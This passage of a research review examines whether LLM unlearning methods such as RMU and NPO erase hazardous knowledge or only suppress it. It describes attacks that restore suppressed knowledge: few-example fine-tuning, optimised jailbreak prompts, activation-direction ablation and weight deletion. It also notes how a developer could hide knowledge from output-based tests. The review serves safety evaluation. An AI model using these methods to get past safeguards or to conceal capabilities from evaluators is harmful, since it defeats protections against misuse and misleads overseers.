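Li and colleagues claimed in 2024 that unlearned models lack hazardous knowledge as well as scoring low. They contrasted unlearning with refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests but which users can get around with prompts called "jailbreaks". They wrote that "even if they are jailbroken, unlearned models lack the hazardous knowledge" that a malicious user needs. In the Center for AI Safety's announcement, they made the stronger claim that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether". In the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, they wrote more cautiously that unlearning "may be a concrete path" to reducing misuse.

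They supported the claim with two tests. In the first, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to pick out the right answer from the unlearned models' activations. They trained it on half the questions and tested it on the other half, and it did only slightly better than chance at every layer. This is evidence against the models representing the knowledge plainly but leaving it out of their answers. The test gives little evidence about knowledge in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

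The second test was an automated search for text that makes a model answer a question it would otherwise refuse. The search succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps. The unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. But Li and colleagues tried only one question from each domain, and they call the experiment qualitative. The gibberish is also odd for a model that is supposed to lack hazardous knowledge, because a person who has never studied virology would give a wrong answer in ordinary English.

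Li and colleagues themselves wrote that because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". In an appendix, they used the first version of their method to unlearn cybersecurity in Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B was made. They then trained the unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss levelled off, and its WMDP cybersecurity score recovered.

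They didn't think this undermined their main proposal, which was for companies that keep their weights private. Such a company can let customers fine-tune a model and then apply unlearning again before anybody uses it. That is a reasonable defence of RMU as a safeguard, but it doesn't help a tester who needs a model that lacks the knowledge. The appendix doesn't settle whether the unlearned model still had the knowledge, because training on the forget set could have taught it the material again.

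Later work has mostly found evidence against the strong claim that unlearning erases knowledge. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang and colleagues conclude that current methods "hide rather than erase" the target knowledge. They compare unlearning to planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Words from the forget set act as the trigger, and even one of them in a harmless question can disrupt the answer.

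### Other formats and unchanged weights

The low scores establish that these models show little hazardous knowledge on standard multiple-choice questions with a standard prompt, but changing just the task can change that result. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) tests RMU and NPO models on three kinds of task built from WMDP, labelled "choose", "option" and "generate". RMU lowered success on all three, while NPO lowered it on the first two and raised it on "generate". A tester who had picked the NPO model as the low group for its multiple-choice score would see it beat its unmodified counterpart on "generate" and might wrongly blame the benchmark.

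*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects Zephyr-7B's activations while the model runs, without changing any weights. The cybersecurity score falls from 43.1% to 26.5%, slightly lower than with RMU, and the MMLU score falls by less than a point. The weights still contain all of the knowledge, and switching off the redirection restores the original model.

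## Relearning: how quickly unlearned knowledge returns

When Li and colleagues retrained an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score recovered, but the training text could have taught it the material again. Other researchers have since run similar experiments with text that doesn't contain the answers. If a little of this training makes an unlearned model answer correctly, unlearning probably hadn't removed the answers from its weights.

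### Where a recovered answer can come from

After relearning, a model can get a correct answer from its old weights, from the new training examples, or from clues in the question, such as three obviously wrong options. Relearning is evidence of suppression only if the experimenter can rule out the examples and the clues.

For a question that nobody could guess, the informational definition of absence makes this precise. As before, *Y* is the right answer and *U*(*θ*) is the weights after unlearning. If *D* is the set of relearning examples and *A* is the answer that the relearned model gives, then

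*I*(*A*, *Y*) ≤ *I*(*D*, *Y*) + *I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y* | *D*)

The first term on the right is how much the examples reveal about the answer. The second is how much the unlearned weights add once the examples are known. If the examples reveal nothing about the answer, any accuracy above chance must come from the weights.

If the answers fail to return, that does not prove the weights no longer contain them, because the experimenter may have used the wrong examples or too few.

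### Ten passages of general biology

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. For comparison, they made two more models from Zephyr-7B, one with NPO and one with refusal training on the same hazardous topics. They then trained each model on a handful of examples. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on WMDP biology, and the modified models scored as follows:

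| Model | Before relearning | After 5 forget-set examples | After 10 retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

The forget set includes papers on which the WMDP questions were based, so five of its texts might directly answer a few questions. The retain-set result is less open to this problem because those examples cover general biology. Ten of them raised the RMU model's score by almost 32 points, or about 400 more correct answers on the 1,273 biology questions that Łucki and colleagues used. Ten passages of general biology can't plausibly contain the answers to that many questions about hazardous biology.

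The RMU model also recovered more completely than the refusal-trained one, although Li and colleagues had presented unlearning as the more reliable protection. Its cybersecurity score similarly rose from 27.7% to 41.7% after five forget-set examples, compared with 42.6% for the original model.

The NPO model recovered less after a few examples, which Łucki and colleagues see as a sign of deeper unlearning. But after 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models had fully recovered. That result is weaker evidence that the knowledge was only suppressed, because 1,000 examples could teach a model much more than ten.

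### Public articles and lists of names

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained unlearned models on background text based on public articles. They found articles on topics related to 15 WMDP questions, had a language model write paragraphs of general knowledge from them, and checked that no paragraph directly answered a test question. After the training, they asked 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. A model unlearned by gradient ascent averaged 1.27 before relearning and 6.2 after it, close to the original model's grade.

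These grades are weaker evidence of returned knowledge than a multiple-choice score, because they reflect how relevant and useful a reply looks. The unlearned models often wrote near-gibberish, so a model that had only regained fluent English would also get a better grade.

A more tightly controlled experiment used lists of common first names. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise lists in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", then made it unlearn them. They retrained it on the same lists, cut off after "Anthony", so that the relearning text never contained "Mark". How often the pair returned depended on how often it had appeared in the original lists:

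| Times the pair had appeared | Relearned model produced the pair |
|---|---|
| 7 | 100% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 1 | 0% |

Their explanation is that unlearning lowers the probability of each word but leaves the associations between words in place, so making "Anthony" likely again makes "Mark" likely too. If real knowledge behaves the same way, facts repeated often in the training data should return easily, and rare facts might not return at all.

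Hu and colleagues also found that recovery weakened the longer unlearning went on. Their RMU model was easy to retrain on multiple-choice questions, but they could not get it to complete sentences again.

### Facts that cannot teach each other

Five or ten examples are unlikely to teach a model much, but they may also be too few to undo thorough suppression. Deeb and Roger designed a test that allows far more training without showing the model the answers.

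The test starts with a set of independent facts, meaning that knowing all but one doesn't help in guessing the last. The developer unlearns the whole set, and the tester then splits it at random into two parts, *T* and *V*, trains the unlearned model on *T*, and tests it on *V*. Because the developer unlearned both parts in the same way, training that undoes suppression on *T* should also undo it on *V*. And because the facts are independent, training on *T* can't teach the model what is in *V*.

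In each experiment, *T* contained 628 facts and *V* contained 157. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as ordinary sentences but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, so that success wouldn't depend on one wording. They summarise the result as a recovery rate:

Recovery rate = (accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after training on *T*) / (accuracy on *V* of the original model after training on *T*)

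The original model also gets the extra training, so practice with the question format doesn't count as recovered knowledge.

They used four datasets:

- Years: major events of the twentieth century and when they happened.
- MMLU: exam questions sorted into ten broad subject areas with little overlap, four of them for *T*, one for *V*, and five for the retain set.
- WMDP-Deduped: 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP, after a deliberately aggressive filter for overlapping questions and tests of skill.
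- Random Birthdays: invented people with randomly chosen birth years, which the model had to learn in a round of fine-tuning before it could unlearn them.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. On the first three datasets, which contain facts from the model's original training, every recovery rate was above 88%. Unlearning had lowered accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%, but this gentleness does not seem to explain the high recovery rates. On Years, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that retain accuracy fell to 25%, and training on *T* still brought back most of the forgotten dates. They also ran the test on Li and colleagues' own RMU version of Zephyr-7B and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

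The recovery rate is not corrected for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 65% on four-option questions. A model that knows nothing would score about 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 38%, not zero. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%. After correcting both scores for guessing, the unlearned model would still have about 80% of the original's knowledge.

Deeb and Roger also checked whether their test detects hidden knowledge that is known to be present. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the layers that had learned the birthdays were untouched. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays, compared with 82% on similar birthdays in the retain set. Training on *T* quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83%.

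The test could still miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, undoing the suppression of *T* might leave *V* hidden, so Deeb and Roger don't treat a low recovery rate as proof that the knowledge was removed.

### Facts learned late are easier to remove

Unlearning looked much more effective on the invented birthdays. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers were below 35%. If the original model gets nearly every birthday right, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of about 25%, so little of the knowledge can have returned with those two methods.

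Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make those changes easier to reverse. They tested only one dataset of this kind, so the explanation is tentative. But in many unlearning studies, researchers first teach a model invented facts and then remove them, such as the details about fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark. A method that works on invented facts may fail on virology that a model learned from thousands of documents in its original training, which is the kind of knowledge WMDP tests.

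An earlier version of the birthday dataset accidentally listed a few names twice, with different birthdays. Using that version, Deeb and Roger recovered the unlearned information. After a reviewer's question led them to find and replace the duplicates, they could no longer recover most of the information for the same two methods.

### Which examples bring knowledge back

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that similar wording matters more than a shared topic for reviving a forgotten fact.

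They used a model that had learned all of TOFU's invented biographies and made it unlearn ten authors. The target questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as date and place of birth. Yoon, Hong and colleagues prepared two relearning sets. One contained other questions about the same authors, such as where a named author was born. The other asked for full names, like the target questions, but about different authors. To compare the wording of two sentences *a* and *b*, they used

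similarity = 1 − *d*(*a*, *b*) / (length of the longer sentence)

where *d* is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other. The average similarity to the target questions was 0.45 for the questions about other authors and 0.23 for those about the same authors.

Training on questions about other authors restored more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the same authors, with all three unlearning methods tested. At one stage of unlearning by gradient ascent, the other-author questions restored names after a few updates, while the same-author questions restored none. This is surprising because only the same-author questions could have taught the model the answers. They contain the forgotten names, sometimes next to the birthplace that the target question mentions.

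Yoon, Hong and colleagues explain this by separating each answer into its standard phrasing ("The full name of the author is…") and the name itself. Unlearning suppressed the phrasing more than the name. Training on data about other authors restores the phrasing, and the model then produces the name again.

BLUR, an earlier benchmark, had concluded that recovery depended on the topic of the relearning text. Yoon, Hong and colleagues point out that its relearning sets differed in size, so some models received more training than others. When they trained for the same amount on every set and took each model's best result, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, meaningless placeholder text worked about as well as text about the books. But they measured recovery by how closely a model's wording matched the original model's answers, and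 that match would also improve if the model merely began to write normally again.

A result from Hu and colleagues' name lists fits this account. English text ending in "Anthony" brought back the "Anthony Mark" pair every time, but Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so in only 9% of tests, the same rate as gibberish. Lists of English women's names, which look like the original lists but contain neither name, brought it back in 20%.

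Yoon, Hong and colleagues also propose paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning. In their tests, this largely stopped the names from returning and did less damage to the model's other abilities. I doubt it would work as well on hazardous knowledge, because TOFU's facts come from fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger also unlearned several wordings of each fact, but the facts learned in original training still came back.

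A relearning attempt may therefore fail mainly because of the tester's examples rather than the model. Deeb and Roger's design handles this well because the questions in *T* and *V* have the same form but contain different facts.

### The objection that relearning teaches

Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some relearning experiments may add knowledge to a model instead of revealing knowledge that was already there.

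Feng and colleagues' main experiment used Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, so its training data can't have included TOFU's invented authors. They trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors and tested it on questions about others. The two sets should have been unrelated, but accuracy on the second set rose significantly. They conclude that TOFU contains accidental patterns that help a model guess. For example, a model might learn which kinds of name go with which countries, or that the correct option tends to sound a certain way.

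So an unlearned model could improve on held-out TOFU questions even if unlearning had removed every fact about the authors. The first term in the inequality above would then be nonzero.

#### Whether a prompt can contain the answers

Feng and colleagues raise a similar objection to prompts. Besides retraining the RMU model, Łucki and colleagues used an automated search to find text that would help the model answer any WMDP question. Adding this text before the biology questions raised the model's score to 53.9%.

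The prompt was 100 tokens long, with each token drawn from a vocabulary of nearly 32,000, so it could carry up to 100 × log₂(32,000), or about 1,500 bits. Feng and colleagues estimate that the answers require 1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55, or about 1,430 bits, which means the prompt could in principle hold all of them.

The answers might require even less room than that. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options, a score of 55% corresponds to only about 0.29 bits per question, or roughly 380 bits in total. But a prompt with room for the answers need not contain them. Łucki and colleagues optimised their prompt on only six questions. The original model, which answers many of the questions correctly, guided their search, but the search had no obvious way to collect answers to the more than 1,200 other questions.

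In another experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the answers, then used it to optimise a prompt on seven questions. When they gave that prompt to the original Llama model, which had neither memorised nor unlearned anything, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have passed on answers or helped the model use what it already knew. In either case, a higher score with an optimised prompt isn't clear evidence that unlearning had hidden knowledge.

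#### Whether the question format matters

Third, Feng and colleagues report that recovery depends on how the tester reads the model's answer. With the optimised prompt, the RMU model scored 53.9% when they took the most probable letter as its answer, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. The pattern was similar after fine-tuning, especially for NPO models, whose scores recovered when the model chose a letter but not when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. Relearning also tended to need fewer examples when the examples had the same format as the unlearning text.

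A model that can pick the right letter but can't explain the answer is less useful to an attacker, but its failure to explain matters less in judging whether the knowledge is present. To choose the right letter far more often than chance, the model must get information from somewhere. If the tester has ruled out the examples and the question as sources, the information must be in the weights, even if it doesn't show in another format.

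#### How well independent facts answer the objection

The direct way to test whether training on *T* teaches a model the facts in *V* is to try it on a model that never knew either set. Deeb and Roger did this with the invented birthdays. The model scored at most 31.2% on *V*, compared with 25% for guessing, so training on *T* taught it very little about *V*. TOFU's multiple-choice questions would have failed the same test.

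But they ran this control only on the birthdays. Running it on the other datasets would require a version of Llama 3 that never read about twentieth-century history or virology. For WMDP-Deduped, the evidence that the facts are independent comes from automatic filtering for similar questions and a manual check of pairs that only just passed the filter. That removes repeated questions, but a model might still learn from 628 questions how WMDP's writers tend to phrase a correct option, so some of the recovered accuracy on WMDP could come from such patterns.

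They are unlikely to account for most of it, because other results point the same way and don't have this weakness:

- Ten general biology examples from the retain set brought back almost the whole biology score, and they weren't WMDP questions from which a model could learn the writers' habits.
- In the TOFU experiment by Yoon, Hong and colleagues, the model had to write an author's exact full name with no options to choose from. Patterns in other authors' biographies might suggest a plausible surname, but not the right name in full.
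- Łucki and colleagues also recovered knowledge without training the model at all. When they cancelled one direction in the activations at each layer while the RMU model ran, its biology score rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original. When they deleted 0.9% of its weights, it rose to 54.0%.

The deletion result is especially hard to explain as teaching, because removing weights seems unlikely to add hundreds of facts about biology.

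### Models that are slow to relearn

Relearning tests can also underestimate a model's knowledge. Some developers train models to resist fine-tuning, so that a user who downloads the weights can't easily undo the safeguards.

Deeb and Roger tested one method of this kind, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal activity on harmful text. They tried a much wider range of ways to train the model than they had elsewhere, and reached the same accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original. A tester who tried fewer might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Łucki and colleagues note that another method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), prevents some fine-tuning attacks but has no effect on others. A tester's conclusion about a model can therefore depend on which kind of fine-tuning they choose.

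*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that slow relearning need not mean less knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi trained models of up to about one billion parameters from scratch, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They trained the filtered models without the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. They trained the DETER models on the same filtered text, but also applied gradient ascent to some of the removed documents at regular intervals. They made a third group by applying RMU to the filtered models after training.

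They then fine-tuned every model on medical papers from the PubMed database. They measured how much text each one needed before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on everything. For the largest models, the results were:

| Model | Fine-tuning text needed | Relative to filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.10 million tokens | 1× |
| Filtered, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens | 1.47× |
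| DETER | 2.09 million tokens | 20.36× |

The filtered model can't have learned any fact that appeared only in the removed documents. The DETER model processed some of those documents, even though gradient ascent pushed it away from them, so its weights must contain at least as much information about such facts. It still needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as the filtered model, so the difference must come from how hard it was to train rather than from a lack of information in its weights.

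RMU had a smaller effect of the same kind. Across the four model sizes that Glarou and Jaggi tested, it raised the amount of fine-tuning needed by 34% to 47%, even though the filtered model had much less medical knowledge to suppress. An RMU model could therefore relearn more slowly than a model never taught the material and still have more knowledge of it.

These figures come from small models, and the measure is rough. The filtered model caught up after only about 100,000 tokens, far too little text to contain the medicine it had missed, so the measure probably reflects the vocabulary and style of medical papers as much as medical knowledge. DETER also slowed progress on medical exam questions, though by the end of the longest fine-tuning run it did no better at this than a more precise form of filtering. Despite these limitations, the main point holds: a tester can't tell how much a model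 knows directly from how quickly it relearns.

### What this does to premise 2

Premise 2 is that the modified model lacks the hazardous capability. Relearning experiments show that this is false for the most widely used unlearned models if the capability is stored knowledge. After training on ten examples of general biology, the RMU version of Zephyr-7B regained about 93% of the original model's above-chance score. A tester validating a benchmark of stored biological knowledge should put this model in the high-capability group.

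The premise also fails for practical assistance if the expected user can fine-tune the model, because anyone can collect ten examples. Keeping the weights private may not help, since some companies let customers fine-tune models they can't download, and Hu and colleagues point out that this access may be enough for relearning. If users can only write prompts, relearning experiments don't show whether the premise holds.

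Unlearned models that do not recover are harder to judge. The one in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, for example, stayed close to chance in biology after retraining. The knowledge could be gone, but the same score could also occur if the retraining examples were unsuitable, if the unlearning method had hidden each fact separately, or if it had made the model resistant to fine-tuning. Such a model is a reasonable candidate for the low-capability group, but a tester would still need evidence that doesn't depend on how easily the model learns.

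## Telling suppressed knowledge from knowledge never learned

A model that relearns slowly may still hold the knowledge, so a tester choosing a low-capability group needs other ways to check for it. Several methods exist, but each needs its own known-groups validation, using models known to have suppressed knowledge and models known to have none. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) ran such a validation with small language models and invented facts.

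### Four ways to look for hidden knowledge

Suppose a model has learned that an invented person was born in Oslo, and a developer has made it unlearn this. A tester could look for the fact in four ways:

- A linear probe looks for the city in a model's activations. The tester trains this simple classifier on some people, then tries it on others. If it beats chance, the activations carry information about the city, whatever the model answers.
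- The logit lens shows which answer a model is leaning towards partway through its layers. A model normally turns only its last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies that final step to an earlier layer.
- Relearning gain comes from a test like Deeb and Roger's. The tester retrains the model on half of the forgotten people and compares the rise in accuracy on the other half with the rise after retraining on people the model never learned about.
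- Answer log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. It requires no access to the model's weights or activations.

Li and colleagues' linear probe did only slightly better than chance on RMU models. That is good evidence of removal only if such a probe can detect suppressed knowledge.

### Models with known contents

Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each one of 12 birth cities. The models would learn and then forget 48 of these people, learn and retain 60, and never learn about the other 48, who served as controls. The experiments used GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, with 596 million parameters and 28 layers. Kaleem turned each into three kinds of reference model, or "anchors":

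- The present anchor learned the facts about both the forget and the retain group, until it answered nearly every question correctly.
- The absent anchor had the same training without the forget group. It is a never-taught reference, and it got 2% to 6% of the forget questions right.
- The suppressed anchor is a copy of the present anchor that Kaleem unlearned with NPO while keeping its lower layers frozen.

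The suppressed anchor must still hold the facts, because its lower layers produce exactly the same activations as the present anchor's. The present anchor's upper layers compute the city from those activations alone. Kaleem made some versions in which only the last layer could change and others in which roughly the top quarter of the layers could.

To compare models fairly, Kaleem used each model's first checkpoint that got at most 15% of the forget questions right, kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on the retain group, and was at most 20% worse at predicting ordinary text.

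### Which measurements detect suppression

Kaleem compares models using a statistic called AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick one forgotten person at random and note their score in the suppressed model, such as the probe's confidence in the right city. Pick another and note their score in the never-taught model. AUROC is the probability that the first score is higher, with a tie counting as half:

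AUROC = P(*s* > *r*) + ½ P(*s* = *r*)

where *s* is the score from the suppressed model and *r* is the score from the never-taught one. At 0.5, the measurement cannot tell the models apart. At 1, every score in the suppressed model is higher, and at 0, every score is lower. With 48 people in each group and no real difference, chance alone would give values between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of comparisons, if the scores were independent.

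The models' answers barely separated the suppressed anchors from the never-taught one. AUROC was 0.52 to 0.55 on the original questions and 0.51 to 0.58 on paraphrases. Kaleem selected checkpoints for their low accuracy on the original questions, which partly explains the first result. The paraphrases weren't used in that selection, so they are better evidence that a model with suppressed knowledge can answer like one that never learned it.

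The internal measurements did much better, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.91 for linear probes, 0.88 to 1.00 for the logit lens in the middle layers, and 0.65 to 0.80 for relearning gain. Comparing the first never-taught model with two others trained with different random seeds mostly gave AUROCs close to 0.5, so ordinary variation in training doesn't explain these results.

This was an easy test for the logit lens because the anchors hide the facts only in their upper layers. In the lower layers, the lens shows exactly what it shows for the present anchor. Kaleem acknowledges that an unlearning method could hide knowledge in ways these anchors don't represent.

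An earlier, unpublished version of the study counted forgetting as specific to the target if activations moved at least 1.5 times as far on the forget group as on the controls. On GPT-2, this rule wrongly rejected a technique that provably erases all the information a linear probe could read, and on Qwen3 it wrongly accepted a suppressed anchor. How far activations move is apparently not a good measure of what information they still contain.

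Two earlier studies checked such diagnostics on cases where the answer is known, although Kaleem writes that nobody had. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) tested unlearning metrics on 30 models trained with the target knowledge and 30 trained without it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) did the same for 20 metrics, using Llama models with one billion parameters. AUROC was 0.927 for the logit lens and 0.816 for the probability of the answer. Neither study included models known to be suppressing the knowledge, which is the harder case and the one that matters for a low-capability group.

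The best metric in that comparison, with an AUROC of 0.971, used activation patching. The tester copies the unlearned model's activations at one layer into the original model and measures how much less likely the right answer becomes. If the copied activations still carry the fact, the original model can use them and little changes. The tester then repeats this with activations from a never-taught model and takes the ratio:

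erasure at a layer = (drop with the unlearned model's activations) / (drop with the never-taught model's activations)

A ratio of 0 means the fact is intact, and a ratio of 1 means the layer contains no more of it than the same layer in a model that was never taught the fact. As a check, Lee, Kim and Jo scored models that had never seen 10% or 50% of the forget set. The average scores were 0.15 and 0.50 for models with one billion parameters, and 0.10 and 0.46 for models with eight billion, so the metric roughly tracks how much of the forget set a model never saw.

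### Results for NPO and RMU

Kaleem then applied the three internal measurements to models unlearned in the ordinary way, without frozen layers. The AUROC against the never-taught model was:

| Measurement | Suppressed anchors | NPO | RMU (Qwen3 only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81–0.91 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.32–0.55 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.82 |

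The RMU model's relearning gain was as large as that of the suppressed anchors, even though the probe identified only 10% of the cities, the same as in the never-taught model. A tester who used only a probe would therefore put the RMU model in the low group, when retraining it would have given them reason to exclude it.

Kaleem reports the same split for NPO, but the evidence is weaker. On Qwen3, AUROC was 0.57 to 0.62 for the last-layer probe and 0.58 to 0.61 for relearning gain. These ranges are practically the same, and chance could explain either. The claim that NPO models relearn much faster than a never-taught model rests on a rescaled measure, where the never-taught model is 0, the present anchor is 1, and the NPO models fall between 0.70 and 0.84. Kaleem warns that this scale is unstable when the two anchors barely differ. That is probably the case here, because a model that already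 answers nearly every question has little accuracy left to gain. The contrast is somewhat clearer on GPT-2, where relearning gain reached an AUROC of 0.69 for one of the two NPO models.

The two results are compatible, even in the RMU model, because a linear probe can miss knowledge that is still there. Kaleem suggests that the weights may remain close to those that stored the facts, even though a linear probe can no longer read the facts from the activations. A relearning gain on independent facts like these is positive evidence of knowledge, so the relearning result should count for more when choosing a low group.

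Other studies using probes have mixed results. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes an internal readout that detects answers a model is concealing. After RMU or NPO, this readout falls to the level seen for items the model never knew, although light fine-tuning can bring some of the knowledge back. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) used a probe for signs of memorised text, and found that gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and "I don't know" training changed the models' outputs but not those signs. A tester therefore can't assume that knowledge is absent just because one kind of probe doesn't detect it.

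### Answers pushed below the level of ignorance

Answer log-probability was the only measurement in Kaleem's study that flagged every unlearned model. It flagged them because they gave the right answer too little probability.

Kaleem reports log-probabilities in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. A difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability, and ten nats is a factor of about 22,000. If a model spread its probability evenly over the 12 cities, the right one would get −2.5 nats. The never-taught models gave the right city an average of −9.0 nats on GPT-2 and −11.4 on Qwen3, presumably because training had made them confident about birthplaces, even for people absent from their training data.

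A never-taught model still has no reason to rank a person's true city below the other cities. The unlearned models pushed it down much further. The table splits this drop, relative to the never-taught model, into the part that also affected the control group and the extra part for forgotten people:

| Model | Drop for controls | Extra drop for forgotten people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, suppressed in the last layer | 14.1 | 22.7 | 36.8 |
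| GPT-2, NPO (two runs) | 15.9–16.8 | 7.8–9.7 | 23.7–26.5 |
| Qwen3, suppressed in the last layer (two runs) | 20.6–21.4 | 38.8–39.4 | 59.4–60.8 |
| Qwen3, NPO (three runs) | 10.0–14.6 | 13.2–31.5 | 23.2–46.1 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1.2 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

The drop for controls is general damage, since no model ever learned those people's birthplaces, and it accounts for most of the NPO effect on GPT-2. The extra drop is over-suppression, meaning the model avoids the right answer more than a model that never learned it would. Like a score far below chance, this can reveal the answer, for example if the true city regularly ranks last.

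RMU over-suppressed the answers least. RMU models also score slightly above chance on WMDP, so their accuracy shows no sign that they avoid correct options, though accuracy is a much cruder measure than log-probability.

### Answers left too likely

Kaleem describes a result from Yang and Yeung's *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) as the same phenomenon, but the gap is in the opposite direction. Yang and Yeung found that the loss of unlearned models was about 2.8 nats below the never-taught level. Because loss is log-probability with its sign reversed, the right answer was about 17 times as likely as in a model that never learned it, so the unlearned models had kept some of the knowledge.

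Yang and Yeung taught invented facts to nine small models from five families, with five runs of each. For every run, they also trained a matching reference without the forget set. They then produced 820 unlearned models. The unlearned models with the 2.8-nat gap had looked adequate because their outputs were close to the reference's on the wordings used in training, but tests with new paraphrases revealed the remaining knowledge. Loss-based methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, mostly suppressed only the wordings used in training.

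Gradient ascent and NPO also often over-suppressed the knowledge, pushing the loss far above the reference model's. An unlearned model can therefore end up above or below the level of a model that was never taught the material, so a tester should try several wordings and treat a large gap in either direction as a warning.

A model's gap from a never-taught reference is meaningful only if it is large compared with the differences among never-taught models. When Yang and Yeung retrained the reference with different random draws, nine in ten of the differences on individual facts were below 0.93 nats in a typical model family and below 2.92 nats in the noisiest. In the noisiest family, a gap of 2.8 nats on a single fact would be weak evidence of a real difference.

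A model whose scores perfectly match the never-taught level may still know the facts. Yang and Yeung took models that still held all the facts and lowered the score of each answer meant to be forgotten by a fixed amount. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed every output-based test. Ordinary unlearning methods can be detected because they miss the never-taught level, but a developer who aimed for that level could hide the knowledge better. Answer log-probability can therefore justify excluding a model from the low-capability group, but not including it. Yang and Yeung note that relearning would expose this kind of suppression.

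### Distilling into fresh weights

A developer could avoid much of this investigation by building the low group from weights that never held the knowledge. Distillation makes this possible by training one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher).

Lee and colleagues found that a bilingual model kept an advantage in Korean after learning to imitate an English-only model, and they saw the same result with arithmetic. One model with 300 million parameters had learned all four operations, and a reference model had learned only addition and subtraction. After learning to imitate the reference, the first model quickly recovered multiplication and division, while a freshly initialised student learned them about as slowly as the reference did. The pattern held at every learning rate they tried.

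Since a teacher that never learned the material is rarely available, the researchers also distilled unlearned models into fresh students. They used RMU, gradient difference and MaxEnt, which makes a model spread its probability evenly over possible answers. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Results were worst for RMU in arithmetic, where its unlearning had already gone poorly. The RMU teacher got 62% of the retained problems and 6.8% of the forgotten ones right, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher.

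Such a student would make a better low-capability model than its teacher, because hazardous knowledge can reach its weights only through the teacher's outputs and the text used for distillation. The developer could also distill the original model in the same way to get a well-matched high-capability model. In the language experiment, unlearning required labels for less than 0.01% of the training text, whereas filtering would require labeling all of it.

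But the student copies whatever the teacher's outputs contain. If the teacher is over-suppressed, the student may also learn to avoid the right answers, and its choices would then carry information about which answers are right. A teacher that spreads probability evenly, as in MaxEnt, should reduce this risk.

Distillation into fresh weights also costs almost as much as training from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore propose a compromise called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and repairs them by distillation:

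damaged weights = (1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*

where *θ* is the unlearned weights, *N* is random noise, *α* sets how much of the old weights to replace and *β* sets the strength of the noise. At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing.

Their WMDP experiment used a much milder version on Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters. It shrank every weight by a quarter, added no noise, and distilled on 0.015% as much text as the original training used. The model relearned biology and cybersecurity more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.9% lower on average. Because it started from existing weights rather than random ones, it could easily have kept some of the old knowledge. The medical models in *DETER* showed that slow relearning alone would not rule that out.

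### From invented birthplaces to virology

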